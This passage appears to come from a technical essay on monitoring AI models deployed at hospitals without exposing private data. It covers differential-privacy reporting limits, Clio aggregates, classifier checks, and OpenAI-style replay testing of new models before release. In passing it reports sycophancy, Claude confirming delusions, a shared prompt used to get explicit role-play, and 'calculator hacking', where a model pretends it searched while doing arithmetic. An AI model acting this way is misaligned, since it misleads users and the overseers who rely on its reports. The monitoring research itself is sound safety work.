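The figure of 14 follows from the definition of differential privacy. Let p(n) be the probability that a report mentions a pattern when n users have it, and assume that a report can never mention a pattern that nobody has, so p(0) = 0. *Scalable Private Partition Selection via Adaptive Weighting* (2025) includes this condition in its definition of the problem: every published item has to come from some user's own data. Since adding one user changes the data by one unit of privacy, the definition limits how much each additional user can raise the probability:

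p(n + 1) ≤ e^ε · p(n) + δ

Starting from zero and applying this n times gives:

p(n) ≤ δ · (e^(nε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

With ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, the limits are:

| Users who have the pattern | Highest possible chance that the report mentions it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million |
| 10 | 1.3% |
| 12 | 9% |
| 13 | 26% |
| 14 | 70% |
| 15 | 89% |

The chance stays tiny and then rises quickly because each additional user can multiply it by about 2.7. (The formula would exceed 100% at 15 users. The 89% comes from applying the same definition to the chance that the report leaves the pattern out.)

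Software can reach these limits if each user has only one pattern. *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy* (2026) credits this result to Desfontaines and colleagues, whose method publishes each pattern with the highest probability that the privacy guarantee allows. An older method adds Laplace noise to each count and publishes the patterns whose noisy counts exceed a threshold. At the same ε and δ, the older method would publish a pattern shared by 14 users about 44% of the time, compared with 70% for the newer one.

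Real users have more than one pattern each, and those patterns must share one privacy budget. If each user could have five, and the hospitals split ε and δ equally among them, a pattern would need about 67 users to have an even chance of being published. *DP-SIPS* (Swanberg, Desfontaines and Haney, 2023) reduces the loss from splitting the budget by running the simple threshold method several times. Each round removes the items already published and uses a larger share of the budget on the rest than the round before.

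Spreading the privacy budget over time also raises the number of users a failure must affect to have a given chance of being reported. If a total budget of ε = 1 has to cover 12 monthly reports, a failure that affects 100 users in a month has at most a 5% chance of appearing in that month's report. It would have to affect 129 users to have an even chance.

The limit doesn't apply to a failure that is already on the hospitals' list, because its row appears every month even if the count is zero. The noise changes the number in the row but can't remove the row. So it makes sense to add a failure to the list as soon as anyone suspects it.

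Liu and colleagues designed Urania to choose random keywords for an empty cluster that passes the size check because of noise, so it can describe something that nobody did. A rare pattern could therefore appear more often than the table allows, but a reader couldn't tell whether it was real or came from random keywords.

If the unit of privacy is the hospital, the same table applies with hospitals in place of users. A pattern at 10 of the 40 hospitals, such as a fault specific to one old record system, has at most a 1.3% chance of appearing. If all 1,000 users at one hospital had the same problem, the chance would still be one in a million. A developer with 12 customers would rarely discover anything this way, since even a failure at all 12 would have at most a 9% chance of appearing.

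### What aggregates have revealed so far

In hosted chat, staff have often had to investigate further after an aggregate gave them a lead. Tamkin and colleagues describe a cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated and removed them. In another cluster, many accounts had used the same elaborate prompt to obtain sexually explicit role-play. Staff also used Clio to find accounts that were reselling access to Claude.

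All three discoveries depended on information that a hospital's report would leave out. The safety version of Clio keeps the links to accounts, has no minimum cluster sizes or automated privacy audit, and lets authorised staff read flagged conversations. Without the account links, the first cluster might have looked like ordinary interest in marketing. In a self-hosted deployment, only the customer could make those links, and a customer running the spam operation would be unlikely to report it.

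Anthropic relied more on aggregates when it checked its safety classifiers. A model scored each conversation in a random sample for how concerning it was, on a scale of 1 to 5. For each cluster, the researchers then compared the average score with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the classifiers had wrongly flagged many requests for help with CVs, questions about network security and combat statistics from *Dungeons & Dragons*, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

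A customer could run this comparison and send the developer only two averages per cluster. The developer could then see which topics to examine, but not which of the two measures was wrong, because the ratings also came from a model.

Two studies from 2026 measured harmful patterns with similar methods. One of them, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), used Clio to search 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe risks to beliefs, for example when Claude confirmed a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140. Signs that the user had actually come to hold distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048%, and signs that the user had acted against their own values, such as by sending a message they later regretted, appeared in 0.018%.

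Sharma and colleagues think the last two figures are probably too low, because people who come to harm may never return to tell Claude about it. The severe rate may be too high or too low. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human rating, but the scale has only four levels, and a moderate case rated as severe would still count as within one level.

At these rates, a hospital with 50,000 conversations would have 38 severe risks to beliefs and nine distorted actions, both below a minimum of 50. All 40 hospitals together would have about 1,520 severe risks to beliefs and 360 distorted actions. Hospital staff probably use a model differently from the public, but the comparison suggests that harms this rare could be measured if customers pooled their counts.

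The researchers needed other data to study change over time, so they used conversations that people had submitted with feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe risks became more common in these conversations, particularly after May 2025. The researchers could not identify the cause, partly because the kinds of people sending feedback may have changed.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) shows how a measured rate can lead to a change in training. From 1 million conversations, Anthropic identified 37,657 in which people wanted advice about their own lives. Claude was sycophantic, meaning it agreed or praised too readily, in 9% of these conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. People also argued with Claude more often about relationships (in 21% of conversations, compared with an average of 15% elsewhere), and Claude was twice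 as likely to be sycophantic when people argued.

Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial conversations for training. In a later test on relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, although Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data. The test used real conversations that users had shared through a feedback button and in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Staff also checked some of the classifier's labels against conversations that users had given them permission to read. A hospital could add a similar feedback button, but most conversations about patients would be unsuitable for sharing.

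### What a count leaves out

If allergy omissions rise from 100 to 200 after an update, the developer knows something is wrong but not why. The model might overlook allergies near the start of long notes, fail to recognise an abbreviation such as "PCN" for penicillin, or cut too much from its summaries, and each of these problems needs a different fix.

More counts can narrow the possibilities, but only up to a point. The hospitals could divide the 200 cases by length of notes, position of the allergy and type of summary. Four groups for each would give 64 combinations, with an average of about three cases in each. Most combinations would fall below any reasonable minimum count, and the noise would hide much of the rest.

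A count also leaves out the sequence of events. A nurse may have noticed the omission immediately, or a pharmacist may have caught it two days later. The model may have corrected the draft when the nurse objected, or insisted that the draft was complete. Each case adds one omission to the count, although the danger to the patient is very different.

Finally, engineers need a case they can run, so that they can see the failure happen, change something and run it again. They don't always need a user's exact words for training. In the sycophancy work, Anthropic could write artificial conversations once it knew how people pushed back. But it needed much more detail than a rate of 9% to do that, and it still tested the result on real conversations.

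### Replaying real conversations with a new model

A developer can also use old conversations to test a new model before releasing it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI cuts off a real conversation after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next answer. Another model then grades the answer for known kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, OpenAI runs the same grader on real traffic to check the predicted rates of misbehaviour.

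The analysis covered about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the replays had correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For harmful content, the figure was 92%, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts. Predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

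For GPT-5.4, however, the replays were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, partly because many rates barely changed. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2. They attribute the error mostly to differences between the test software and the real product.

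OpenAI excluded business accounts and API traffic, so it can learn little from these tests about self-hosted use. One substitute for the excluded data is WildChat, a set of public conversations. Replaying 100,000 of them correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons. The predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations.

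Customers could probably run such tests themselves and return only rates, though no published work seems to have tried this. The developer would send each hospital the candidate model and a grader. The hospital would replay its stored conversations with both the old and the new model, then send back two counts for each kind of failure. The comparison might be more realistic than OpenAI's, because the hospital could use the same server and settings it normally uses.

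For allergy omissions, each hospital would need to replay only the 1,000 or so conversations a month whose notes mention an allergy. No nurse would correct the new drafts, so the grader would have to compare them with the notes. With 4,000 tokens of notes and a 500-token summary per conversation, this would take about two hours per model at the machine speeds assumed earlier. Staff would then spend a little over an hour reading the flagged drafts from both models.

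If the new model made twice as many omissions, the 40 hospitals would confirm about 180 with it and 90 with the old one. The developer would learn this before the release, and no patient would have received the faulty summaries. But the developer would have to trust the hospitals with an unreleased model. It could limit the test to a few of them, though the counts would then be smaller. Testing five candidate models at ε = 1 each would also use a total of ε = 5 for everyone in the stored conversations.

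Replays are harder for agents because the right answer may depend on files and databases that have since changed. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes giving the new model the recorded results of the old model's actions. A customer could then replay 50 past cases, for example, without contacting any live system, and report how often the new model reached the same conclusion as the old one. This works only while the new model takes roughly the same steps, because there is no recorded result for a file the old model didn't open.

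OpenAI has another model invent the missing results. In a test on its own employees' programming sessions, this model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past results and read-only network services. A judging model then did no better than chance at picking the real session from a pair. A hospital could give a local model similar access, but building the copies would take considerable work.

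Replays still can't find very rare events. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a test of 1 million. The 40 hospitals would need five months to collect 10 million conversations.

### From an alarm to a rewritten example

The following procedure is a proposal for getting from a count to a case that engineers can use. It resembles what Anthropic did before the 2024 US elections, when suspicious clusters led to further Clio runs and then to limited reading by staff. Here, the hospitals' own staff would do the reading:

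1. **Raise an alarm.** The developer compares each monthly total with earlier ones. If about 100 omissions a month is normal, it could investigate any total above 130. With 20 categories of that size, chance alone would cause a false alarm every two or three years.
2. **Ask a narrower question.** The developer might ask how many of the omissions involved notes longer than 3,000 words. Each hospital reviews the question, runs it and contributes to a new pooled total.
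3. **Read the matching cases.** Staff at each hospital read the conversations that the classifier flagged, which takes about 45 minutes for 15 conversations.
4. **Send a rewritten example.** One member of staff replaces the patient, dates and unnecessary medical details, and another checks the result. The hospital sends it only if the model still makes the mistake.

The times in this table are assumptions, with two weeks for each transfer into or out of an air-gapped site:

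| Step | What it discloses | Connected hospital | Air-gapped hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | A pooled total | Up to 32 days after the failure | Up to 44 days after the failure |
| Narrower question | The developer's suspicion, to the hospitals; another pooled total, to the developer | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Reading | Patient and staff conversations, to authorised hospital staff only | 1 week | 1 week |
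| Rewritten example | One altered case, and the fact that this hospital had one | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |

An example could therefore take up to about 10 weeks to arrive from a connected hospital and 17 from an air-gapped one. An air-gapped hospital could save two weeks by sending its example together with its answer to the narrower question. These estimates may be optimistic, because Anthropic found its pilot with outside researchers slow and resource-intensive even though all the data were on its own servers. Anthropic began the pilot in February 2026, sampled conversations in April and May, and gave the researchers about 60 days to analyse the results.

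The rewritten example is the weakest point for privacy. It comes from one conversation, so neither a minimum size nor differential privacy protects it. The rewrite might turn Margaret Hale into a 58-year-old man with a kidney infection, but somebody on her ward could still recognise an unusual series of events. Sharing the example would also reveal that the hospital had at least one omission, even if it relied on hospital-level noise. The hospital could send the example through an independent coordinator that removes its name, although an unusual template might still identify the hospital.

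Rewriting can also remove the cause of the failure. If the model missed the allergy because of an abbreviation, and the staff wrote "penicillin" in full, the model would no longer miss it. The hospital should run each version about 30 times. If the original fails in 1 run in 10, 30 runs have a 96% chance of showing at least one failure. If only the original fails, the staff have changed something important and should try again. If neither fails, the omission may be largely random, and a single example won't help the engineers much.

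The developer could use a few good examples to write many artificial ones for training, as Anthropic did for sycophancy. The hospitals could then rerun their stored conversations through the corrected model and report only the new rate.

A single severe event won't show up in any total, so this procedure can't begin with an alarm for that kind of failure. The hospital's staff would have to notice the event, perhaps with a local classifier that alerts them immediately, and start at the third step. The FDA's investigation of GLP-1 drugs also began with reports of possible harm, and the totals from Sentinel came later. A hospital that treated a severe event as urgent could read the case and send a rewritten version within days, if it had agreed in advance who may approve the release.
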